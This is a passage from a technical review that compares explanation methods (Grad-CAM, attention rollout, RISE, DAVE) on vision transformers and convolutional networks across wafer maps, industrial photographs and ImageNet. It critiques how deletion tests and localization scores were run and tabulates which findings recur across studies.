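This comparison is hard to interpret because the network, the method and the resolution all change together. ViT-Tiny divides the wafer into 256 patches, while Swin-Tiny's last grid has only 2 by 2 cells, so its Grad-CAM map is four values stretched over the whole wafer. The maps for the convolutional networks also marked out little more than quadrants, and no method could rank small defects accurately with so few values.

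To separate these effects, the researchers ran other methods on the same ViT-Tiny:

| Method on ViT-Tiny | Deletion area |
|---|---|
| Rollout through all 12 blocks | 0.211 |
| Attention from [CLS] in the last block | 0.367 |
| Grad-CAM at the last block | 0.492 |

The paper attributes 42% of rollout's advantage over convolutional Grad-CAM to reading attention directly and 52% to combining the blocks. The second comparison is sound, since both methods use the same matrices. The first depends on Grad-CAM's score, which is almost the same as the random score of 0.480. The paper says only that Grad-CAM targeted the last encoder layer, and one of its figures shows a blank Grad-CAM map for this network. As an earlier section explained, patch tokens have no gradient at the output of the last block when the classifier reads only [CLS]. The ablation may therefore have measured the effect of a blank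 map rather than the performance of a working version of Grad-CAM.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues used a layer with a usable gradient, and Grad-CAM did better than rollout, the reverse of the wafer result. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM had a box score of 0.93 to rollout's 0.64, and a slightly higher Faithfulness Estimate. This counts against a general rule that rollout suits these transformers better, but it doesn't refute the wafer result, because the networks, pictures and measures all differ.

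Swin is central to the paper because it is a transformer but keeps a spatial grid. If the grid, rather than the type of network, decides which method fits, Swin should behave like the convolutional networks and not like ViT-Tiny. Its deletion area of 0.432 is closer to theirs. But in the run with a random control, Grad-CAM on Swin scored 0.440 against 0.475 for random order, and on insertion it was no better than random. These results show that Grad-CAM can run on a transformer with a grid, but they give little evidence that the resulting map is faithful on wafers.

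### What RISE and the blur fill reveal

With 4,000 masks, RISE scored about 0.1 on all four networks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reasonably infers that the original gap came from the methods and not from what the networks had learned. It also acknowledges that the best results came from a method that uses no information from inside the network, and it presents its hypothesis as a guide to compatibility, not a guarantee that the matching method is best. The test somewhat favored RISE, because RISE's masks and the deletion procedure both set hidden areas to zero.

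Blur fill reversed the order. ResNet18 with Grad-CAM became best at 0.559, and ViT-Tiny with rollout dropped to just ahead of Swin-Tiny, at 0.693. On a wafer map, zero stands for background, so setting a pixel to zero removes the record of a failed chip. Blurring a cluster of failed chips leaves a smudge in the same place, which the network may still recognise. That hurts a method that picks out small clusters precisely. Zero fill is the more natural choice for these data. The paper also gives no random-order scores for blur fill, so it is unclear whether any of the methods did better than random under it.

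A smaller experiment used photographs of industrial objects from the MVTec AD collection, with the task of telling defective ones from good ones. The networks had prior training on ImageNet, and each had one training run. For 200 defective objects, the results were:

| Network and method | Deletion area | RISE, deletion area | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
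| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Rollout has the worst deletion area of the four paired methods but the best overlap with the actual defect. RISE does worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks with a spatial grid, and finer masks did not change this. The RISE result is the strongest evidence for the paper's interpretation of Swin, which behaves like the convolutional networks in this comparison.

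Some of the areas may be large for reasons that have little to do with the maps. Black patches on a photographed object could themselves look like damage, which would keep the probability of "defective" high in any order of removal. Scores for a random order would have shown whether this happened. A few rankings were the same as on the wafers: full rollout beat attention from the last block (0.770 to 0.857), RISE beat rollout on ViT-Tiny, and Grad-CAM did worse on DenseNet121 than on the other two networks with a spatial grid.

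### DAVE's results

Wróbel and colleagues compared DAVE with six other methods on ImageNet, using ViT-B, DeiT-B, DeiT III-B and DINO, a transformer trained without labels. They did not include Grad-CAM. They ran the other methods with default settings and don't report the baseline or step count for Integrated Gradients in the main paper.

In each cell, the first number is the percentage score in the grid pointing game and the second is the percentage of attribution inside the object's box:

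| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 / 58.5 | 36.1 / 64.2 | 31.7 / 68.1 | 37.0 / 72.2 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 / 60.8 | 54.6 / 68.2 | 53.8 / 77.7 | 37.5 / 76.0 |
| Method of Chefer and colleagues | 55.0 / 80.8 | 55.5 / 79.6 | 52.3 / 81.9 | 50.0 / 81.6 |
| DAVE | 60.2 / 78.6 | 63.5 / 82.2 | 65.8 / 82.4 | 51.3 / 83.4 |

DAVE leads in seven of the eight columns and beats Integrated Gradients by a large margin in all eight. Its lead over the best competitor is smaller, ranging from 1.4 points on DINO to 11.9 on DeiT III-B in the grid game. For attribution inside the box, its lead is at most 2.6 points, and Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method is ahead on ViT-B. That method assigns only one number to each patch, so DAVE's finer detail made little difference to this measure.

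Wróbel and colleagues also removed pixels, starting with the least important, and plotted the probability of the target class for ViT-B and DeiT III-B. DAVE's curves were the flattest, which they take as a sign of faithfulness. This is again an insertion test run in reverse, so it doesn't show that the network loses confidence quickly without the pixels DAVE ranks highest. The paper presents the result only as curves.

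A higher location score doesn't mean a more exact account of what the network computed. In the grid game on the plain B-cos transformer, DAVE scored 84.0, the transformer's built-in explanations scored 79.7, and Integrated Gradients scored 58.0. The built-in explanations add up exactly to the logit, but DAVE loses this property by averaging over altered pictures.

All of these numbers come from the team that proposed DAVE. That team also studied how the range of rotations and the noise affect DAVE's results, an advantage that methods run at default settings did not have. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues six months later did not include DAVE.

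### Which results recur

AttnLRP's advantage over Integrated Gradients in locating objects appears in both of the 2026 studies that tested the two methods, although on DINO the grid scores are almost equal. The table separates such findings from those that depend on one protocol:

| Finding | Measure | Networks | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients does well when the top pixels go first and badly when they stay longest | Deletion and insertion | VGG16, ResNet50 and three [CLS] transformers | Recurs in results from Wu and colleagues and from Zhang and McMillan |
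| Combining attention across blocks beats the last block alone | SaCo and deletion | ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and ViT-Tiny | Recurs on ImageNet, wafers and industrial photographs |
| AttnLRP locates objects better than Integrated Gradients | Boxes and picture grids | Four [CLS] transformers | Recurs in results from Nishankar and colleagues and Wróbel and colleagues |
| The method of Chefer and colleagues beats Integrated Gradients | SaCo, boxes and picture grids | Five [CLS] transformers | Recurs in results from Wu and colleagues and Wróbel and colleagues |
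| Grad-CAM locates objects better than Integrated Gradients | Boxes | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2 | Recurs across six networks, but in one benchmark |
| Grad-CAM misses the object | Boxes and outlines | Two sizes of EfficientViT | Recurs on both measures, but in one benchmark |
| Grad-CAM is less stable than Integrated Gradients | Max-Sensitivity | ViT-B/16 | Reverses with another implementation |
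| Grad-CAM is less faithful than Integrated Gradients | SaCo | Three [CLS] transformers | Reverses with five groups of pixels instead of ten |
| Rollout beats Grad-CAM on other networks | Deletion | ViT-Tiny against Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks | Only on wafers with zero fill |
| RISE beats the method paired with each network | Deletion | ViT-Tiny, Swin-Tiny and two convolutional networks | On wafers for all four, on industrial photographs only for ViT-Tiny |
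| DAVE locates objects best | Boxes and picture grids | Four [CLS] transformers | One team's test of its own method |
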